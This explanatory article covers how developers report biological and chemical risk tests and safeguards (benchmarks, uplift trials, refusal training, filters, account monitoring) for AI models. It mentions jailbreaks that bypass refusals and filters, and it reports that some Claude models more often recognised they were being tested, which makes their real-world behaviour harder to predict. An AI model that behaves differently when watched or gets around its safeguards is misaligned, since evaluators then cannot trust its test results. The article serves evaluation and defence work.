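# Publishing evaluation and safeguard reports with biological and chemical AI models

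## What is published when a biological or chemical AI model is released?

A model report is a document that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model publishes alongside the model. It describes the model's purpose, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Some developers call it a model card or system card. Most readers want to know whether the model suits their work. Some AI models have biological or chemical abilities that could help a person make a weapon, and reports on these models have a wider audience. Governments and biosecurity specialists check them for signs of danger, other developers look for methods to copy, and would-be attackers can read them too.

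### Two families of model

General-purpose models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on nearly any subject. A student can describe a failed experiment to one and get a list of likely causes. The same help would be useful to someone trying to grow something dangerous, and the two requests can look much alike.

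Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Some estimate the properties of existing biology, such as how easily a virus with a given sequence spreads or which drugs it resists. Others design something new, such as a protein that binds to a chosen target. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) uses vaccine work to show that the same model can have good and bad uses. A model that predicts how deadly or contagious an emerging virus is can guide vaccine design, but it could also guide someone who wants a more harmful variant.

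The chemical counterparts of these models generate or score small molecules, most often candidate drugs. Drug developers need to predict toxicity to avoid it, and a poisoner would want the same ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model so that, within hours, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them already known. Much work remains after a molecule is listed, since somebody has to make it and test whether the prediction was right.

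The distinction between language models and biological design tools goes back to Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He argued that language models mainly widen access by bringing existing knowledge within reach of untrained people, while design tools mainly raise the limit of what an already skilled group could achieve. Together, they might let more people reach that higher limit. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, AI systems now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but how much they add to the overall risk remains substantially uncertain.

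The families have also begun to overlap. Language models can now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and operate other software, including biological AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) noted in its spring 2026 horizon scan that Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched products built specifically for the life sciences. This matters for model reports because testing a language model alone may understate what it can do when connected to a protein-design program.

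Universities build most biological AI models and rarely publish risk testing. Publishing it is close to standard among the large companies that build most of the leading language models.

### What the recipient gets

"Releasing a model" can mean several things, because a developer can release the parts separately. Carter and Butchello discuss each part.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. Other scientists can use it to judge the developer's technical contribution, but the model has no useful ability before training. The training data are the examples the model learned from. A skilled user with the code, the data and enough computing power can train a model that performs as well as the original. A developer who publishes both the code and the data and withholds only the trained model is therefore relying on the cost of computing to stop others from reproducing it.

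When a model's code and training data are public, withholding its weights gives less protection if the model is small, as many biological AI models are. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, found reported training runs that ranged from about one day on a single graphics processor to a cost in the high millions of dollars. For models at the low end of that range, publishing the code and data comes close to publishing the model, because others can retrain it with little computing power.

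The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code can use the model's full ability on their own machines, where nobody else can see their queries. They can also train it further on data they choose, remove the developer's safeguards, and share copies. The developer can't undo any of this, and once the weights are public, some version of the model will probably remain available permanently.

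With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can then check who the users are, record their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out that even a simple count of queries per user can reveal unusual behaviour. Hosting can also bring in more users, because a biologist without programming skills or a powerful computer can do little with a file of weights. Even a completely open model may therefore be out of reach for most people who would have a good use for it.

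Many developers combine these options. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted service. It gives the weights to users who can show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and publishes a smaller version openly for academic research.

Sources disagree about how many biological AI models have published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies most biological AI tools as open-weight. Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models it surveyed, published code for running the model for 58%, and published training data for 46%. The two sources may well cover different sets of models. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of its information from scientific papers, so it could have missed weights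 posted elsewhere. Both sources agree that few developers restrict access. In Epoch AI's survey, under 4% of models were available only through an API.

### Tests, safeguards and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Model reports contain several kinds of these evaluations, and results from one kind can't replace results from another.

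Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model and compare the scores. The scores do not measure whether a person could complete a whole experiment with the model's help.

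In red-teaming, testers act as attackers to look for a model's weaknesses. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, including specialists in chemistry and biological risk (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). A red team can prove that a model will give hazardous advice by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it won't, since someone with more time might have succeeded.

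An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. The comparison is needed to show how much the model helped. In an early classroom exercise, students obtained worrying answers from chatbots within an hour, but Sandbrink noted that nobody checked what a similar group would have found on the internet.

Later studies did include such a group, and their results vary with the task. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, though the novices got modestly further through the steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. These findings are compatible, because handling liquids and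 cells takes more skills that are hard to put into words than analysing a sequence on a screen does. A statement that a model "provides uplift" means little unless the reader knows who the participants were, what they had to do and which model they had.

Developers respond to such results with safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk of misuse. Developers may filter out hazardous requests, train the model to refuse them, check who the user is, or leave hazardous material, such as the genomes of certain viruses, out of the training data (data exclusion).

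Developers use tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which it needs stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the examples of Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's "High", levels at which each company tightens security around the model and adds protection against misuse. Several companies have applied stronger safeguards without proof that a model had reached the threshold, because their tests could not rule out that it would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The presence of these safeguards therefore does not mean that anyone has demonstrated the danger.

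### From model cards to system cards

Model reports grew out of a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages, like the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The concern at the time was different. Commercial face-recognition systems had made the most errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors came to light only after the systems were in use. A model card would state who made the model, what it was for, what it was unsuited to, what data the developer had tested it on, and how well it worked for different groups of people. The paper included two worked examples, one for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one for a model that detected toxic comments.

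Mitchell and colleagues wrote for software developers, policymakers and people whom a model might affect, all of whom would be worse off if the model performed badly. With dangerous capabilities, the concern is that a model may perform too well, which reverses the developer's incentives. A company that wants to look good will try to get the best performance from its model on an ordinary test, but on a test of whether the model can help with weapons, a low score looks better, and a half-hearted test can produce one.

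The term "system card" uses the word "system" because a model seldom works alone. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a card for how Instagram ranks posts. Meta reasoned that describing one model can't explain a product that combines several models with other software. It also admitted that too much detail could help malicious people reverse-engineer a system, which has remained a problem for system cards since.

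A year later OpenAI appended a system card to its technical report on GPT-4. The company credited both earlier formats and extended the card to cover safeguards outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card listed twelve risks, including the spread of weapons. It also compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version that went on sale, to show what difference the safeguards made.

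The documents that developers publish about their AI models have no standard name. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that OpenAI publishes system cards for its leading models, that Meta has a library of 22 system cards which mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram rank content, and that Google prefers "model card". A document's title therefore doesn't reliably show whether it contains any tests for biological or chemical danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, calls all these documents model reports and finds little consistency in the detail they give.

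### Three jobs for one document

A report on dangerous capabilities informs outsiders. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and independent experts need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that test results give society time to prepare for upcoming capabilities. The report can also set an example for others, who can criticise, repeat and improve on a test if the developer explains it properly. Developers can also use the report to explain an access decision, such as publishing the weights or admitting only vetted users.

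Each of these is an argument for publishing detail, but detail also carries risks. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. In a model report, a sample test question printed with an expert answer could be such a hazard.

An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to choose from and doesn't know which are worth pursuing, so pointing out a potent one saves them much of the search. A sentence that names one dangerous step at which a model excels might do this without giving any technical details. Bostrom added that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

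A hypothetical case shows how the three jobs can conflict. A university laboratory trains a model to predict which mutations allow a respiratory virus to escape the antibodies that a vaccine produces. Vaccine designers want the model. In testing, the laboratory finds that the predictions also hold for several more dangerous viruses, so it decides to keep the weights on its own server and vet users. Colleagues elsewhere complain. To convince them that the restrictions are justified, the laboratory would have to publish how accurate the model is and for which viruses, but stronger evidence would also make the model more attractive to someone who wants to misuse it. Other laboratories would like to run the same test on their own models, but sharing it would mean giving them a list of virus variants that shows which ones escape antibodies.

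If a laboratory publishes only that testing raised concerns and that researchers may apply for access, it reveals nothing dangerous. But readers can't tell whether the concerns are real or whether the laboratory found nothing and wanted to keep a useful model from its competitors. Another laboratory could publish the same notice without running any tests.

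## What should a report say about tests for dangerous capabilities?

A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation means little to a reader who doesn't know how the developer ran the test. STREAM, a standard McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists 28 details an outsider would need to check such a score. They wrote it for benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They offer only preliminary advice on uplift studies, because these are experiments on people and raise problems that a fixed set of questions does not.

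Each of the 28 criteria has a "minimum" and a further list for "full credit". For example, one criterion covers the human experts whose scores serve as a comparison. At minimum, the developer must state how long the experts had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also state how it motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question. On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, a full point if it also includes all or most of the further list, and no points if it lacks any part of the minimum. The details must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that a benchmark's makers published in their own paper unless the report repeats them.

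STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could describe a hopeless test in full and still get top marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because a reader with all the details can see that the test is hopeless. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

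### What each category lets a reader judge

The criteria fall into six categories. The first, threat relevance, requires the developer to name the kind of attacker it has in mind, the route to harm, and the AI model abilities that would help. McCaslin and colleagues give sample text about a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, whose main obstacle is laboratory technique. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to that group, but it is much weaker evidence about a state programme that already employs virologists. Readers therefore need to know which attacker the developer had in mind to judge whether the test was a sensible choice.

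The developer must also state which scores would count as evidence for or against the model having the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the sample text, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. If the developer did not choose the scores in advance, it may have decided that the result was reassuring only after seeing it. Finally, the developer must include a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and note whether the sample is typical of the test.

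A report should state how many questions the test has, what form the answers take, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people grade the answers, it should give their qualifications and say whether they knew which answers came from a model and how often they disagreed. If another language model does the grading, the report should name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with a human expert's. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and gave them higher scores. Overly strict grading can also make a model look safer than it is, for example when a grader accepts only one unit of measurement and marks correct answers in other units wrong.

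The elicitation criteria help a reader interpret a low score. The model may have lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or been given a poor prompt and no tools. Only a lack of knowledge is reassuring, because an attacker may find a way around refusals and write better prompts. Developers must therefore state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, whether the testers tried to bypass them, and what prompts, tools and computing time they used. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with additional software, longer time limits and scoring that counts the best of five answers.

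They recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards isn't always more capable. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training the other version not to refuse had also made it less capable.

The developer should report the model's average score, usually its best score as well, a measure of uncertainty and the number of times it ran the test. The best score matters because an attacker may need only one good answer. The measure of uncertainty matters most for short tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answered about half of 33 independent questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%. Two models ten percentage points apart on such a test could easily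 be equally capable. The developer must also state whether it repeated the test under other conditions, such as with different tools, so that readers can see whether it reported only the most flattering set-up.

A score of 60% could be alarming or trivial depending on how people do on the same questions. Under "baseline performance", the developer must describe the people it compared the model with, how it recruited them and how they scored. "Expert" can mean anyone from a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory to a doctoral student in a neighbouring field. Experts who had too little time, or no reason to try, will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Without a human comparison, the developer must explain why there is none and offer another reference point, such as the score of a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with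 each other has a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model can look acceptable next to the last one while the series becomes dangerous.

The final category, interpretation, covers how the developer got from the scores to a decision. The developer must state its conclusion about the model's level of risk, which tests led to it, and what results would have changed that conclusion. Under other criteria, the developer should report how long safety staff had to consider the results before release, any serious disagreement among them, and a forecast of how much better the model might perform once users find new ways to draw out its abilities. The forecast should cover three to six months, or one to two years if the developer will publish the weights. These details help an outsider distinguish a considered judgement from one made in two days under pressure to launch.

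### One test in two formats

A single choice in test design can matter a lot, as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio shows. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at how OpenAI used this test in its o3 report. OpenAI stated that the model had to choose one correct answer from several options. In that format, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

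SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. A list of five statements allows 31 possible answers in this format, compared with five in a single-answer question, so guessing and elimination help much less. When SecureBio used this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the single-answer version may have reached a ceiling, so the test could no longer separate the two models. The fall from 59% to 44% is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI could have explained what the easier format might hide. It gave that kind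 of explanation for ProtocolQA, a test in the same report that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The format also affects comparisons with people. The virologists scored 22.1% on the harder version, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44% on the same version. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues redrew its chart with expert scores added. In the new chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. But Reed and colleagues note under the chart that, on the virology test, the experts took the harder version and the model took the easier one.

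### Three reports from spring 2025

The virology test was one example from a wider comparison in which Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed that any company had published by then. For most tests, two of the three graders worked independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people could reach different grades with the same criteria.

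| Report | Published | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals are lower than 28 because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when a model does. Three others apply only when the developer has a human comparison, and two only when it has none. That leaves at most 23 criteria for any one test, which is probably why Reed and colleagues count out of 23. Some tests have even lower totals because other criteria don't apply to them.

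Reed and colleagues found that eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met at best. No single report came close to that combined result. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but not the expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores but not labelled confidence intervals. The developers could easily have supplied much of the missing information by copying one another's good practices, or by taking the number of questions and the expert scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

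None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these gaps. No developer published a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, gave full details of elicitation, or said concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a sample question could contain hazardous information, or could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and that details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. But they think one redacted question would carry little risk and would tell readers far more than a general description.

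Fear of helping an attacker is a weaker excuse for the missing conditions. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. Its report on the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 also left out information that readers needed to interpret the result. Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), points out that participants with only the internet scored 25% and that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet score. That puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense if scores can go above 100%, but the report did not give their range. Publishing the range seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

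### Reports since 2025

These counts describe reports that are now more than a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and called for repeating the comparison on later models. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM as a first version and expected to revise it. A reader of a 2026 report should check it against the criteria rather than assume that developers have filled the old gaps or left them open.

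OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June for a model focused on the life sciences, reuses the open-ended form of ProtocolQA from the o3 report. Reusing a test lets readers compare models over time, provided that the questions, grading and elicitation have stayed the same. OpenAI would need to report those details for each model, even when they have not changed.

Companies are now also compared on how many tests they run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. A STREAM grade instead measures how thoroughly a report describes tests, and a company could double its number of tests while describing each in a single line.

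Outside testers have supplied some of the details that developers left out in 2025. SecureBio states in its published assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that it tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also states that OpenAI had disabled its filters. Readers of either document can therefore rule out a filter blocking the question as the cause of a low score. The GPT-5.5 assessment also tells readers that the testers had about a week, which helps them judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

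### Biological AI models and chemistry

STREAM fits language models best. Its sample text often refers to questions, written answers and human experts who took the same test, but a model that outputs protein sequences can't answer a question about a failed experiment. STREAM's six categories still apply to biological AI models, but the developer has to fill them in differently.

The threat model usually changes from an untrained person to a skilled group. Lists written for the oversight of laboratory research can help a developer decide what to test, because they single out work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts, resist drugs, or escape vaccines and diagnostic tests. For each property, the developer can report separately whether the model predicts it from a sequence and whether the model can design a sequence that has it, since a model may be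 good at prediction but poor at design. The report should also name the broad groups of organisms that the test covered, since good results on one family of viruses may not carry over to another.

A report should give the number of sequences in a test, rather than the number of questions, and describe how closely they resemble the training data. A model can do well on near-copies of its training sequences and fail on new ones. Developers often use a second program to rate the model's designs because laboratory measurements are slow and expensive. Until someone makes and measures a design, its score shows only that the two programs agree. A report should therefore state which scores are based on laboratory results.

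Finding out what these models can do includes training them further. A developer who left the genomes of dangerous viruses out of the training data should report how the model performs after testers train it on some of those genomes, or state that nobody tried this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, repeats the warning that testing a language model and a biological tool separately can miss what they can do together. The maker of a small protein model can't test it with every available agent, but can state which ones it tried.

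Human experts are often a poor baseline here, because people don't predict the effect of a mutation by reading thousands of letters of sequence. STREAM offers a more useful alternative, in which the developer can compare the model with the best available tool and explain what the difference would mean for an attacker. A model that does no better than a tool anyone can download adds less risk than its raw score suggests, although the warning about ratcheting applies to these comparisons too.

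Reports should present chemical tests separately from biological ones. McCaslin and colleagues treat the two together, but a section with "ChemBio" in its title can be almost entirely about biology. Reed and colleagues list twelve tests or versions of tests from the three 2025 reports, and only one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has chemistry in its description. According to Ho and Berg, that benchmark has 408 chemistry questions and 1,273 biology questions, many of which read like a science quiz.

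Recognising a known poison, predicting whether a new molecule is toxic and planning how to make it are different skills. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their precursors. A developer could use these lists to test whether a model recognises known hazards, but they are little help in testing a model that proposes unlisted molecules. A report may also discuss the same skill as a benefit in one section and as a risk in another. OpenAI's report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 puts medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities and its chemical risk tests in a different chapter, so readers have to read both to learn what the model can do with molecules.

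### Whether a well-reported benchmark measures the risk

A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion without showing whether its benchmarks have much to do with making a weapon. Ho and Berg raised this objection in June 2025, after examining what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public benchmarks were saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

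A model that does badly on test questions that are easier than real laboratory work probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because real work involves difficulties that the questions leave out. In ProtocolQA, for instance, a model must find an error deliberately inserted into a published protocol. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They rate the Virology Capabilities Test more highly because it covers practical knowledge that people seldom write down.

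Sceptics of the biological risk from language models stress that an attacker needs manual skill, which takes practice, and a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests cannot measure whether someone could overcome these obstacles. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They also thought that the tests could not rule it out, so they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

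Benchmarks have since lost much of their remaining use for the strongest models. Developers can still cite scores below those of human experts as evidence that a weaker model poses low risk, but GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's fixed sets of questions. It also did well on longer, multi-step tasks, though SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the randomised trial mentioned earlier, tested manual skill directly. It gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants received training only in laboratory safety and had to choose their own materials. The main measure was how many completed three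 core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models could beat virologists on a written test, but they made no detectable difference to whether beginners could complete all three tasks.

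It would be wrong to cite these percentages as proof that language models don't help beginners, because so few people succeeded that the true ratio between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in the trial. These results don't support a conclusion much stronger than that of Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, which writes in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that it has some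 confidence there was no large effect.

The participants' records suggest why models with strong test scores helped beginners so little. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Four in ten participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

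The trial's result could also overstate or understate the risk. Participants started with a working laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, which would make success easier for them than for a real attacker. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models available now are stronger. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

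*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the computer-based study in which language models made beginners about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Its tasks came from benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so the objection that benchmarks leave out the laboratory still applies. The models also often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so a benchmark score in a model report is a poor guide to what a beginner using the model would achieve.

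Developers can't run a laboratory trial for every release. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors says that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. That is less than the $2.9 million the author estimates for LAB-Bench, the benchmark collection that contains ProtocolQA. The author proposes about two trials a year, which would cover several models at once and show how far the benchmarks can be trusted between trials. A model report could then name the trial that supports its interpretation and state how much higher the new model scores than the models in that trial. The proposal only works if the developer can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds more risk than expected, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

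## What should a report say about safeguards?

A developer can claim in one sentence that its model has safeguards. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) says that the new model comes with the safeguards Anthropic developed for its most capable models. This may well be true, but customers could not tell from the claim what the safeguards block or how often they fail.

To judge a safeguard, a reader needs to know which misuse it is meant to prevent, how the developer tested it, what the model can still do with it in place, how much legitimate work it blocks, and who could remove it. These details depend on whether the safeguard acts on the training data, the model's behaviour, individual requests and responses, or an account's activity over time.

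### Training a model to refuse

Large language models learn hazardous knowledge from their training text. To stop a model sharing it, developers train the model further on examples of requests it should decline. This changes how the model tends to respond, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the refusals, can still draw on that knowledge.

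Developers can measure refusals with two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of hazardous requests the model handles without giving dangerous help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of innocent requests it turns down. A report should include both, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless.

A report should also break the results down by topic and by length of conversation, because one overall average could hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5. The new model did slightly worse on single requests, mainly those about illegal substances, but better in longer conversations about biological weapons.

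Refusal tests reliably predict a model's behaviour in real use only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both versions expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A report on refusals should therefore state how often the model appeared to recognise the test.

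Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training, so a report on an open-weight language model should not present refusals as a lasting safeguard.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both. When it finds hazardous content, it can stop the answer or pass the request to a less capable model. Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and that Opus 5 answers those requests instead. A blocked user can still get whatever Opus 5 will provide, so a report on Fable should include test results for the two models together. A score for the underlying model with its filters off measures what an attacker could gain if the filters failed, but not what an ordinary Fable user can do.

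The developer should name the misuse that the filter targets, because this decides what counts as a failure. Anthropic did this in May 2025 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its report on the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The company was mainly worried about someone using the model throughout a weapons project, which would take many answers. It therefore gave priority to stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any hazardous question, and accepted that a single harmful answer might occasionally get past the filter.

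Filters miss some hazardous requests and block some innocent ones. Because hazardous requests are rare, even a good filter may block mostly innocent ones. Suppose users send a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous questions and 9,999 innocent ones. A developer who reported only the 95% would leave out the wrongly blocked questions, which make up about 99% of everything the filter blocked.

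In its o3 report, OpenAI gave a figure for the unsafe requests its filter would miss. Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get hazardous biological help from the model and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. The filter would have blocked all but four of these, or 98.7%. OpenAI warned that this figure did not account for people who change tactics after being blocked.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake for Anthropic's filters. The filters cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about virology, so biologists could meet far more blocks than it suggests.

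Biologists had this problem with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the filters sent an almost absurdly broad range of biological questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

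These cuts must have made a large difference to users, but the percentages alone don't show how often Fable blocks a legitimate question. Readers would also need the total number of biology requests and the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. The effect on safety is unclear too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which could be true if nearly all the blocks removed were false alarms. Anthropic could support the claim by publishing how many requests from the same hazardous set each version fails to block.

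### Monitoring of accounts

Someone could spread a dangerous project over many questions that each look innocent. Developers therefore also look for patterns in an account's history, and staff review the suspicious ones. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

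A case like this is evidence that monitoring can find misuse, but it doesn't show how many similar users went unnoticed. A developer could estimate that by asking testers to open ordinary accounts and simulate misuse over several weeks. The report could then state how many of these accounts the monitoring staff found, and how much help the testers had received by then.

Monitoring affects legitimate users even when it blocks nothing. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could be a problem for a company with confidential research. Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, discuss similar monitoring for biological databases and warn that operators often don't know enough about normal behaviour to judge what is unusual. The developer can also switch monitoring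 off at any time. A report should state how long the developer keeps records, whether any customers are exempt, and how many people it investigated or suspended by mistake.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI quantify

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It placed the model below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level.

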